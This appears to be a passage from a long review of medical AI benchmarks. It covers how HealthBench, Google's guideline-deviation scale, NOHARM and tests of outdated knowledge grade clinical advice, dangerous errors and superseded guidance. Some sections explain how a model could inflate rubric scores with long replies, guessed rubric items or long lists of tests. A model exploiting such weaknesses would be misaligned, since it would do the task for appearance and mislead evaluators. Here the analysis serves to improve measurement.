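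The letter shows that long lists had an advantage, but it does not estimate how much of the 55-point gap they explain. Differences between graders could also have contributed, because the physicians' 34% came from an earlier publication. A later version of the model, o1, did well in an experiment where listing more diagnoses could not have helped. Brodeur and colleagues gave it the records of 76 emergency patients and counted how often its first diagnosis was right. With only the information available on arrival, o1 was right 67% of the time, against 55% and 50% for two physicians. By admission to hospital, when much more was known, the figures were 82%, 79% and 70%, and o1's lead over the better physician was no longer statistically significant. These leads are much smaller than 55 points, though diagnosis is a different task from managing a patient.

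Physicians also do badly on HealthBench. They scored 0.13 without AI. When they could start from replies by OpenAI's April 2025 models, they scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone. Their score without AI was probably low partly because their answers were short, as with physicians' low scores on ClinConsensus.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a smaller test built from conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the test written for clinicians, describes how OpenAI reduced 15,079 candidate conversations to 525 tasks with the help of 190 physicians. About half of the tasks are about diagnosing or treating a patient. Most of the others involve medical writing, such as notes and summaries, or searching for evidence.

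Each rubric went through three stages of review. One physician held the conversation, wrote the criteria and rated the model's reply from 1 to 7. Another physician independently reviewed the task's realism and the rubric's quality. A final adjudication resolved ambiguities and confirmed the criteria were clinically accurate. This process should catch contradictions like the one Hisada and colleagues found in an original HealthBench rubric.

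The points again run from −10 to +10. A newer model, GPT-5.4, does the grading, and the main comparisons average eight replies per task.

OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, so scores are lower than they would be on a typical day's questions. It over-represented difficult cases by a factor of about 3.5, and roughly a third of the tasks come from physicians who were trying to make the model fail. The physicians judged difficulty by how OpenAI's models had replied, which may put those models at a disadvantage against competitors that fail on different cases.

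For comparison, OpenAI had physicians answer tasks in their own specialties, with internet access and no time limit but without AI. On questions about patient care, the physicians scored 42.7, while ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals that ran on GPT-5.4, scored 51.0. The gap was far larger on writing tasks, at 32.1 against 64.1. GPT-5.4 on its own scored only 34.6 on writing, so much of the product's lead there probably came from its instructions and tools rather than from better medical knowledge.

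HealthBench Professional also corrects for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that developers could use long replies to raise scores without making a model more useful. On a scale from 0 to 100, the adjustment is:

> adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters in the reply − 2,000) ÷ 500

Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points by the same formula. The rate seems well chosen to offset the effect of general wordiness. When OpenAI raised GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium, replies grew by about 1,300 characters and raw scores rose by 3.9 points, of which the adjustment removes 3.8.

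OpenAI now applies the same kind of adjustment to the older tests, at 2.99 points per 500 characters for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. If OpenAI set these rates in the same way, length affects scores most on the hard conversations and barely affects them on the criteria that physicians validated.

A model can still gain by guessing what is on the rubric. In the aspirin example, each of the 20 available points is worth 5 on the 100-point scale. Adding a 500-character paragraph lowers the score by 1.47, so the paragraph raises the score on average if it has at least a 30% chance of earning one rubric point. The length adjustment also does little to discourage long lists of tests, since thirty test names might take up 600 characters and lower the score by less than 2. Only negative criteria can substantially lower the score for recommending an unnecessary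 biopsy.

### Scores in September 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as corrected on September 22, 2026, contains the following scores. The main figures are adjusted for length, and the raw scores are in brackets. Sol, Terra and Luna are GPT-5.6 models.

| Model | Professional | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 (68.2) | 58.3 (56.9) | 36.6 (34.2) | 95.5 (95.4) |
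| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 (64.1) | 57.0 (55.6) | 33.1 (31.1) | 95.5 (95.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 (62.4) | 57.0 (58.7) | 32.7 (34.3) | 95.1 (95.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 (59.8) | 55.8 (55.4) | 32.0 (31.4) | 95.1 (95.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 (57.2) | 56.5 (58.4) | 31.5 (33.8) | 95.6 (95.7) |

Astra's score ranges from 36.6 to 95.5 depending on which conversations and criteria are used. A score of 58.3 on HealthBench means that the average reply earned a little over half of the points on the physicians' list, after penalties and the adjustment for length. None of these scores is the percentage of correct answers.

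Terra and GPT-5.5 both beat Astra on raw HealthBench scores, but Astra leads after the adjustment. Terra's replies averaged 2,285 characters and Astra's 1,760.

Length may also explain why scores appear to have fallen since 2025. OpenAI's chart for GPT-5 shows the reasoning version scoring 67.2 on HealthBench and 46.2 on HealthBench Hard, with no adjustment for length. Both scores are well above the raw scores of every newer model in the table. If GPT-5's replies averaged about 3,700 characters, the current formula would put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests. Replies of that length are plausible, but other changes in how OpenAI runs the test could also have contributed.

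OpenAI considers the best models close to HealthBench's "noise ceiling", where further differences in score may reflect inconsistencies in the criteria and grading more than differences in quality. On HealthBench Consensus, all five models score within half a point of each other. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress, and reports that gains on it have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better.

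OpenAI's September 3 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 63.4 for Astra (later corrected to 64.7), 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and graded their answers with its own GPT-5.4. When Fable 5.1 refused a request, OpenAI used Opus 5 instead, so the score of 58.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

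Small gaps between these models, such as the 0.4 points between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could easily be chance. If scores vary from task to task about as much as they did in the Inspect Evals runs, an average over 525 tasks has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points either way. Newer models have since come out, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

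## How are dangerous errors and contraindicated advice graded?

An average score barely reflects dangerous answers when they are rare. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on each of 995 health questions, but gives potentially fatal advice on another five and scores 0 on those. Its average is 0.796, so it would rank above a model that scores 0.79 on every question and never gives dangerous advice.

Dangerous answers can also cluster. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test on which leading models handled children's symptoms correctly almost every time but gave dangerous advice on particular groups of questions. A small test could easily miss such a group. Even if a model gives no dangerous answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 1%.

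Researchers grade errors by severity, as hospitals have long done. Harm scales from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality grade what happened to a patient, from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. The Dean and Barber scale scores the harm that a medication error could have caused when the outcome is unknown. People who grade language models nearly always have to judge potential harm too, because no patient has acted on the answer.

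### Google's four-point scale

Bergamaschi and colleagues give each answer a single grade. The table shows the scale and the percentage of answers at each level for the weakest and strongest of the seven Gemini models they tested. The models had only a description of the patient, without search or supplied documents.

| Grade | Meaning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
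| 4, adherent or acceptable | Matches the recommendation, or is another clinically appropriate choice, such as an equivalent drug | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| 3, minor deviation | Not ideal but safe, such as leaving out routine monitoring or ordering a test too early | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| 2, moderate deviation | A clinically important omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | 16.9% | 9.4% |
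| 1, major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening condition | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Guideline adherence in this study is the percentage of answers graded 4. The automated grader checks for major deviations first, then moderate ones, then minor ones, so the worst error determines the grade. The thorough but outdated aspirin reply, which scored higher than the correct one under a points rubric, would probably get a 2 here.

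The detailed grading instructions define a major deviation, the lowest grade, more narrowly than the table suggests. It covers only contraindicated treatments that could kill, grossly unsafe doses and failures to deal with an emergency. Prescribing a drug that makes a patient's other illness materially worse is a moderate deviation, and so are many other contraindicated prescriptions. The rate of major deviations is therefore not the rate of contraindicated advice, which the study doesn't report separately.

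The results also show that adherence can improve while the most dangerous errors hardly change. Adherence was 7.7 percentage points higher for Gemini 3.6 Flash than for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but their rates of major deviations were 0.71% and 0.78%, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have done better, at 0.49%, but the margins of error still overlap, even with 3,200 scenarios and five answers to each.

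Gemini 3.8 Flash's adherence rose only from 83.1% to 84.6% when it searched the web, drafted four answers and merged them. The strongest models scored near or above 90% on listing possible diagnoses and on complications. They did worse on choosing tests and worst on planning treatment, where they tended to leave out a specific therapy or a safety check before starting a drug.

Nine primary care physicians also wrote plans for a separate set of 200 scenarios. Their adherence was 50.5%, and four of their plans (2%) were major deviations. After they saw an AI recommendation and could revise their plans, adherence rose to 70.0% and two major deviations remained. These counts are too small to show that the AI prevented dangerous errors. More than half of the scenarios required hospital or specialist care, which primary care physicians don't usually provide, and the study had no comparison group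 that revised its plans without AI.

### How Google generated the patients

Testing for contraindicated advice requires questions about patients for whom a standard treatment is dangerous, and a random sample of questions would contain few. Bergamaschi and colleagues found such cases systematically by having a language model turn each of the 436 BMJ Best Practice articles into structured records.

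For treatment, the record is a decision tree. Its branches depend on how ill the patient is, which other conditions they have, which drugs they can't take and whether earlier treatment worked. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, one branch leads to an electric shock for an unstable patient, and another to drugs that control the heart rate and prevent clots for a stable patient. The model also extracted lists of possible diagnoses, tests and complications.

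Automated checks then compared each record with its article and flagged any drug, dose or test that the article didn't mention, even if it was medically correct. For each branch or list item, the model wrote scenarios for two to four patients, some typical and others atypical, borderline or acutely ill. Further checks tested whether the patient's details led to the intended branch without giving away the answer. Scenarios that failed were rewritten up to five times.

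This produced 32,621 scenarios from the 354 US articles. The main test uses 3,200 of them, divided equally between diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications.

The method covers far more situations than physicians could write by hand, but specialists did not write or audit the scenarios individually. Bergamaschi and colleagues found rare errors in the decision trees and occasional cases where the setting was unclear, for example whether it was emergency treatment or a later hospital stay.

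### NOHARM rates every action

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) grades each action separately, so it records which actions were dangerous, unlike a single grade per answer. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built it from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient.

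The test draws on a set of 16,399 consultations, from which only recent ones with a specialist's reply were kept. Three physicians picked 149 candidates from ten specialties and altered details that might identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed each case, and any one of them could reject it. The final test has 100 cases, ten per specialty.

Next, eight language models proposed good and bad actions for every case, 17,278 in all. Merging duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three doctors rated each action independently, giving 12,747 ratings. For an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, for example, appropriate actions include a urine test and a standard antibiotic, while prescribing opioids for the pain is inappropriate.

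The doctors used a nine-point scale that combines two older ones. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method is used to judge whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, and the WHO levels describe how bad the harm would be.

| Rating | Judgement of the action | Error it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe harm if the model omits it |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate harm if the model omits it |
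| 7 | Appropriate | Mild harm if the model omits it |
| 4 to 6 | Benefits and harms roughly balanced | None |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild harm if the model recommends it |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate harm if the model recommends it |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe harm if the model recommends it |

Doctors might rate "start low-dose aspirin" a 3 or a 2 for the healthy 67-year-old, but a 1 for someone of the same age with a recent bleeding ulcer. The scale therefore covers contraindicated advice without a separate category. It also doesn't penalize a model for recommending only one of several equivalent drugs.

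The 2025 version of the study summarised the results in three measures. Safety starts at 1 for each case and falls with every error:

> Safety of a case = 1 − (weighted errors, up to a maximum of 25) ÷ 25

A mild error counts 1, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25. Two moderate errors and a mild one add up to 11, which leaves a Safety of 0.56. A single severe error reduces Safety to 0, and good advice cannot raise it again. The published figure is the average over all cases.

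Completeness is the percentage of cases in which the model recommended every action rated above 7. Restraint is the percentage of recommendations that are appropriate rather than doubtful (rated 4 to 6), excluding harmful ones because Safety already counts them. A model that recommends eight appropriate actions and two doubtful ones has a Restraint of 80%.

A revised version from July 2026 added 1,000 variants of the cases, newer models and a larger study of physicians. It relies mainly on precision, the share of a model's recommendations that were right, and recall, the share of necessary actions that the model recommended. Both measures count a moderate error 8 times as much as a mild one and a severe error 24 times as much.

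Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. In the 2025 version of the study, which tested an older set of models, rates reached 22.2%.

Every model also did worse on the variants, in which physicians had changed details of the case that should not have affected the advice. A model's rate of dangerous errors therefore depends partly on how someone describes the problem.

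### Most severe errors are omissions

In the revised study, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, compared with 76.6% in the 2025 version. Models seldom recommended something dangerous, but they often left out a test, treatment or warning that the specialists considered vital.

A test that counted only harmful statements would miss most of this. It would also favour cautious models, because a model that recommends little has few chances to recommend something harmful. In the 2025 version, Safety was highest at intermediate levels of Restraint. OpenAI's models scored higher on Restraint than the others but lower on Safety and Completeness. Prompting GPT-5 to recommend more made it safer, but the same change reduced the safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended freely. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to doubt safety tests that count a refusal or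 a very short answer as safe.

Counting omissions as errors can reward long lists, as in the rubric for unexplained weight loss. NOHARM limits this by also penalising harmful recommendations. Adding a penalty for length barely changed the ranking of the systems. But the raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost, so a model is probably penalised little for ordering expensive tests that do no good.

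Physicians also omit a lot. In the 2025 version, ten physicians who answered some of the cases scored below the best model on Safety and below the average model on Completeness, with no difference in Restraint. The revised version replaced this comparison with a randomised study of 101 US physicians. Each handled six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI.

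Physicians did better when they could use AI, but still worse than leading models alone. Those who used the supplied GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. They also thought of appropriate actions that it had not suggested. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced better results than GPT-5.4 alone.

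### Counting errors or counting cases

A rate of severe harm is hard to interpret without knowing what would happen with no advice. Wu and colleagues therefore included a "No Intervention" control, an imaginary adviser that reassures every patient and never orders a test or treatment.

In the 2025 version, the adviser that did nothing made 29 severe errors across the 100 cases. It exposed more patients to severe harm than any model did, but a ranking by number of severe errors would put it ahead of the worst models, which made more.

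Both results are possible because the models concentrated their errors in fewer cases than the do-nothing adviser, which spread its 29 severe errors over at least 23 of the 100 cases. No model made severe errors in more than about 22 cases, so any model with more than 29 severe errors must have made more than one in at least one case.

If a patient's symptoms suggest a heart attack and a model leaves out the ECG, the blood test and the trip to hospital, NOHARM could record three severe errors for the single mistake of not suspecting a heart attack. Wu and colleagues treat most actions as independent but acknowledge that real decisions are more closely linked. Counting the cases with at least one severe error avoids this duplication and shows how many patients are at risk, but it doesn't distinguish a case with one severe error from a case with five unrelated ones.

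The revised version reports the control by case, and doing nothing could lead to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst system. The numbers of core cases, actions and ratings are the same in both versions, so the rise from at most 29 cases to 37 probably comes from new rules for converting the doctors' ratings into levels of harm.

The control also shows that in 63% of cases, a model could recommend nothing without risking severe harm. Across all the systems, most severe errors were omissions. If that was also true of the worst system, it probably missed something vital in about half of the other 37% of cases.

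### Why one study finds under 1% and the other up to 25%

Across all of Google's set-ups, including those where models could read the source article, between 0.18% and 0.87% of answers were major deviations. NOHARM's lowest rate of severe harm is more than three times the highest of these rates, probably mainly because the two studies define severe errors differently.

Google's lowest grade requires a direct and usually urgent risk of severe harm. WHO's definition of severe harm also includes a shortened life and major long-term loss of function, which can result from failing to order a needed test. Google's instructions class a missing scan for a suspected blood clot in the leg as a moderate deviation. A specialist rating for NOHARM could easily give the same scan a 9, because such clots can travel to the lungs and kill. Moderate and major deviations together made up 10% to 18% of the Gemini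 models' unaided answers, which is within NOHARM's range.

Google's grader also ignores most omissions about later care if an answer recognises an emergency and recommends basic treatment and hospital admission. The same applies if the answer recommends urgent referral to a specialist. This is reasonable for advice to a primary care doctor, who would not perform the later procedures. A model can't avoid penalties by recommending admission for everyone, because unnecessary admission counts as a moderate deviation.

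The cases also differ. NOHARM's cases came from doctors who were unsure enough to ask a specialist, and the specialists' list of actions gives a model about 42 chances per case to make an error. Google's scenarios came from reference articles, and the checks ensured that the details pointed to one branch of the guidance. But many describe emergencies, where a model has more opportunity to make a fatal mistake than in NOHARM's mostly non-urgent consultations.

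The choice of models explains part of the gap. Google tested only its own Flash and Flash Lite models, while NOHARM's main comparison included systems from many developers. Prompts also affect the results. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on research led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which 20 models responded to prepared clinical instructions. They made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time, and 10.1% when the prompt included a brief safety reminder.

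Google's grader may also miss some major deviations. Physicians found only one in the 200 answers that Bergamaschi and colleagues used to calibrate the grader. The grader caught it, but a grader that misses half of all major deviations would have had a 50% chance of catching it too. Bergamaschi and colleagues say that the grader needs testing on answers with more severe errors.

The two studies measure different things, so neither figure can be treated as the overall rate of dangerous advice. A measure like Google's major deviations is more useful for estimating how often a model might send home a patient who is having a heart attack, while NOHARM's rate better reflects how often a specialist would find something seriously wrong or missing.

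### Is potential harm the same as harm to patients?

None of these studies observed an injury. Doctors judged what might happen if someone followed an answer exactly. In practice, a patient might ignore the advice, a pharmacist might query the dose, or worsening symptoms might make the patient return for care in time. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of events in real care. Nordqvist notes that the Mount Sinai study did not measure injuries or treatment outcomes either.

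The best evidence for the objection is a trial, cited by Bergamaschi and colleagues, in which primary care clinics were randomly assigned to use an AI system that advised their clinicians. Treatment plans received better grades, but treatment failure within 14 days did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

The trial doesn't show that the grades were wrong, though. Fourteen days is long enough for an untreated infection to get worse but too short for most missed cancers or badly controlled diabetes to do visible damage. Rare injuries are also hard to detect in a trial. If bad advice seriously injured one patient in 2,000, a trial with 2,000 patients in each group would have one such injury on average, too few to distinguish from chance. Grading on paper can cover thousands of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, so it is better suited to finding dangerous errors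 than to predicting how many people they will hurt.

The number of people hurt also depends on who reads the answer. A doctor may notice that a plan lacks an obvious test, but a member of the public probably won't. Both Google's scenarios and NOHARM's cases give the model a clinical description of the patient, which someone asking at home could rarely write. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study with ordinary people (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*) because near-perfect exam scores do not necessarily carry over to real use. The risk of severe harm could therefore be higher for people who consult a chatbot alone than the Google and NOHARM studies suggest, even if many of the errors those studies count would never hurt a patient under a doctor's care.

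## How can a test tell that advice is out of date?

Some of the bad advice a model gives was good when the model was trained. To recognise outdated advice, researchers need a record of medical bodies' past and current recommendations, and they have to update it as the recommendations change.

### How fast medical guidance ages

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) checked 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures for later evidence that would call for an update, such as a new harm or a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect. Such evidence appeared within 5.5 years for half of the reviews and within two years for 23%. For 7%, it had appeared before the review came out. Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date more than twice as fast as the rest.

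Guidelines seem to last about as long. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) re-examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency and estimated that about half were outdated after 5.8 years. It recommended checking guidelines every three years. According to the agency's report, *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), seven of the 17 needed withdrawing, including those on heart failure and depression, and three were still sound, including the one on cardiac rehabilitation.

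Advice on some topics goes out of date much faster. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 recommendations that NICE, England's guideline body, was continuously reviewing. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it, and the median for drug recommendations was 335 days. Ordinary NICE guidelines last about five years. A pandemic is an extreme case, and some updates only fixed links or wording.

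A grader can't call advice outdated just because its source is old, since most updates to systematic reviews don't change the conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* looked at reviews by Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews. Of the 204 updated reviews that pooled results for a main outcome, only 8 changed their conclusion. In *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 64% of 8,477 Cochrane reviews had never been updated, but they note that on some topics no important new evidence has appeared.

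Advice with a recent publication date can also rest on old evidence. Hellbrecht, Könsgen and colleagues (2025), in *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*, examined 49 guides that explain guidelines to patients. The median guide came out 36 months after its evidence search. Most of that delay came before the guideline itself was published, a median of 25 months after the search.

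### Why a model may repeat the older version

A model learns from text written over many years, and much of the outdated advice in that text is not marked as outdated. Older advice has also had more time to spread through news stories, websites and later research.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) looked for this pattern in Dolma, the public text collection used to train the model OLMo 2. They counted how often each Cochrane review's title appeared in it. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Updated Cochrane reviews usually keep their titles, so the counts can't cleanly separate an old version from its replacement. A direct test would be to train similar models on different mixtures of old and new text.

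### Four tests of what models remember

The tests below are closed-book, meaning the model answers from memory, without search or supplied documents. Vladika and colleagues built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions from Cochrane reviews, and MedChangeQA, a subset of only questions whose answers had changed. Wu, Xu and colleagues (who are not the team behind NOHARM) built a test first called DriftMedQA and later ConflictMedQA, described in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025). *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* uses two versions of one guideline. Guan, Jin and colleagues introduced TempoMed-Bench in May 2026 in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*.

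| Test | Where the change comes from | What the model does | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChangeQA | Cochrane reviews whose verdict changed | Answers "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" | 512 | 8, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 |
| ConflictMedQA | Current HIV and diabetes guidelines, plus "outdated" versions that the researchers wrote | Endorses or rejects a piece of advice | 4,290 | 7, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 |
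| Infectious-disease cutoff study | COVID-19 guidelines of August 2021 and June 2023 | Picks from multiple-choice options | 363 | GPT and Llama models, up to GPT-5 |
| TempoMed-Bench | Successive versions of real guidelines | Picks from options that include the outdated advice | 721 | 14, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 |

### Reviews that changed their verdict

To make MedRevQA, Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o mini turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of the three labels. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the label had changed for 512 of them. Two annotators checked all 512 by hand. One of these questions is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2011 reviewers called for better trials, so the label was "not enough information". The 2019 reviewers found that antibiotics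 may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly, so the label changed to "supported".

A third of the repeated questions in MedChangeQA changed label, compared with 8 of 204 reviews that changed their conclusion in the earlier study. MedChangeQA covers up to nine versions of a review and counts any move between its three labels. The most common move was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, so many of the changes are gains in certainty that might not have reversed a doctor's advice.

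The eight models gave the outdated label in 32% to 41% of their answers. Random guessing among three labels would match the outdated one 33% of the time, so these percentages alone are weak evidence that the models drew on old reviews. Six of the eight models agreed better with the old labels than with the new ones, though often only slightly.

The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated advice. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong label. Some models cited decade-old reviews. On the full MedRevQA set, average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. All the models had training data that ran into 2023, so a lack of newer text can't explain a decline that began in 2017.

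### Does knowledge stop at the training cutoff?

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. The infectious-disease study suggests that this date strongly affects whether a model's advice is current. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose training probably covered the 2023 COVID-19 guideline, all scored above 90% on recommendations that had changed since 2021. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, with cutoffs before June 2023, did much worse.

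The study attributes the gap to fresher training data rather than to larger models. But the two older models are also weaker in general, so they might have done worse on any medical question. Adding recommendations that stayed the same between the two versions would help separate these explanations. If the older models did nearly as well as the newer ones on those, their earlier training cutoff would probably explain the gap.

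To build TempoMed-Bench, Guan and colleagues collected more than 20,000 papers that looked like guidelines and used a language model to link successive versions by the same organisation on the same topic, which gave 3,411 series. Where the full text was available, a model extracted direct contradictions between the newest version and an older one, and another model checked them. Each of the 721 resulting questions has five options: the newer advice, the older advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

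When Guan and colleagues grouped the results by the year of the newer guideline, accuracy fell in a roughly straight line from older guidelines to more recent ones, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. They suggest that recent guidance appears less often in training text than older guidance, which has built up years of citations. So a model may have learned little about a guideline published a year before its cutoff.

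This explains why accuracy declines before the cutoff, but not why it doesn't collapse afterwards. One possibility is that a model was already trained on the trials behind a new guideline. In the German sample, guidelines came out a median of about two years after the search for evidence, which leaves plenty of time for the trials to enter training data. The test could also miss a moderate drop, because it averages only about 40 questions per year and the margin of error for a single year's accuracy is around 15 percentage points.

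Both studies may be right. COVID-19 guidance attracted so much attention that new recommendations probably spread through the web within weeks. Guidance on a less prominent disease may take years to become as common in training text.

### Which wrong answer did the model pick?

TempoMed-Bench also records which wrong option a model chose. GPT-5 picked the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% and the two other wrong answers 2.9% combined. If its errors were random guesses, it would have picked the other two wrong answers about twice as often as the outdated one, but it picked them about a fifth as often. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, picked the outdated advice 25.3% of the time and the other wrong answers 14.0%, so a larger share of its errors look like guesses.

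Some of this difference could come from how the questions were written. A language model made up the two other wrong answers, and real past advice may sound more convincing. The difference is still stronger evidence of outdated knowledge than the MedChangeQA percentages, because the extra options give a rough estimate of how often a model picks a wrong answer for other reasons.

GPT-4o chose the outdated advice in 7.6% of its answers, half as often as GPT-5. But it answered "I don't know" 36.7% of the time. When it chose a medical option, it chose the outdated one 14% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.

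### Models are worse at recalling old guidance

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the outdated option correct. The models' accuracy on these questions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current versions. In one comparison, GPT-5 answered 79.7% of the current questions correctly and 37.7% of those with the older year.

This seems to conflict with the idea that models cling to old advice. Guan and colleagues suspect that training makes models forget the old advice. Another explanation is that models often ignore the year and give the advice they rate best, which is usually the current advice. That would do little harm to a person asking what to do today, but it matters more to someone judging whether a patient's treatment in 2015 met the standards of the time. It also means that researchers should give an automated grader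 the text of the earlier recommendation instead of relying on the grader's memory to recognise outdated advice.

In a further experiment, models had to say whether they agreed with the old and new statements, based on the latest guideline available in each year from 2000 to 2026. If a model dated a change correctly, its answers would switch from the old statement to the new one in the right year. GPT-5's answers did this for 3.6% of the changes, apparently 2 out of 55. For 78%, they fluctuated from year to year in no sensible pattern. The standard is strict because each change requires 54 answers. If all of them had to be right, a model that got each one right 97% of the time would pass on only about one change in five, still far more than GPT-5 did.

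### Invented changes and real ones

Wu, Xu and colleagues took 195 current recommendations and, instead of looking for past ones, wrote a contradictory version of each by hand, which they called "pseudo-outdated". They altered details such as an age limit, a diagnostic threshold, the choice of treatment or the strength of the recommendation. A language model then placed both versions of each recommendation in 11 patient scenarios, making 4,290 in total. Ten of every 11 scenarios included something that might sway a judgment, such as the patient's own diagnosis.

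GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90% of cases but rejected the altered advice in only 39.5%. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, was the best at rejecting altered advice, at 80%. Wu, Xu and colleagues also measured how often a model accepted both sides of a contradiction:

> conflict ratio = pairs where the model endorses both versions ÷ pairs where it endorses at least one

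The lowest ratio for any model was 0.34. For changes of treatment, the average across models was 0.53.

These results may have little to do with outdated knowledge. A model that agreed with everything would endorse all of the current advice, reject none of the altered advice and have a conflict ratio of 1. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B tend toward this pattern, so the test probably measures how readily they accept plausible medical advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues describe the problem more accurately in the November 2025 version of their paper, where the abstract refers to rejecting "incorrect" recommendations instead of "outdated" ones.

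Researchers can invent changes to any guideline, make every pair a clear contradiction and compare different kinds of change. But some pairs differ only in the strength of the recommendation, such as "may consider" and "should recommend", and a model could reasonably accept both. More importantly, medical bodies may never have recommended the altered version, so a model that endorses it has not necessarily learned outdated advice.

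Real changes are harder to collect. TempoMed-Bench started with thousands of guideline series and ended with 721 questions, partly because many older guidelines aren't freely available. Its "current" answers can be outdated for the same reason, since some of its newest versions date from as early as 2008 and a later version may exist that the researchers could not include. Still, testing whether models repeat abandoned medical advice requires real past recommendations. ChronoEvo, the test in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), also uses them.

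### Outdated or just wrong?

Newer models still make many mistakes about current rules. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models between July and October 2026 on Australian rules, including those on subsidised medicines, billing and vaccines. Answering from memory, the models got between 51.5% and 92.7% of the questions right, and GPT-6 Astra Pro scored highest. Epstein notes that a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had learned an older version of the rule or no version at all. On a few questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, wrong answers included an older rule, another country's rule and the rule for the general population.

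To call an answer outdated, a grader has to find an earlier recommendation that it matches and the dates when that recommendation was in force. The sample aspirin reply meets this requirement. The answer "everyone should start aspirin at 30" is wrong rather than outdated, because the US panel has never recommended it. The grader should also check whether the answer agrees with another body's current advice. If it does, the model may have followed a different authority or answered for a different country.

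Some researchers define outdated knowledge more loosely. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, asked a model whether it accepted current cancer recommendations. When it rejected one, they treated its alternative as "non-current" knowledge, even if no guideline had ever contained it. This definition works for deciding what to teach a model next, but it would exaggerate the share of errors caused by outdated knowledge because it also includes things the model made up.

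The four tests in the table measure whether a model accepts or selects old advice that is shown to it. None of them grades advice that a model writes in its own words, and a model may offer old advice unprompted more or less often than it accepts or selects it. Researchers could grade free text in the same way by adding the superseded recommendation to each rubric as a separate criterion. An answer that met this criterion would count as outdated, and one that met neither the old nor the current criterion would count as another kind of error.

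### When the answer key is out of date

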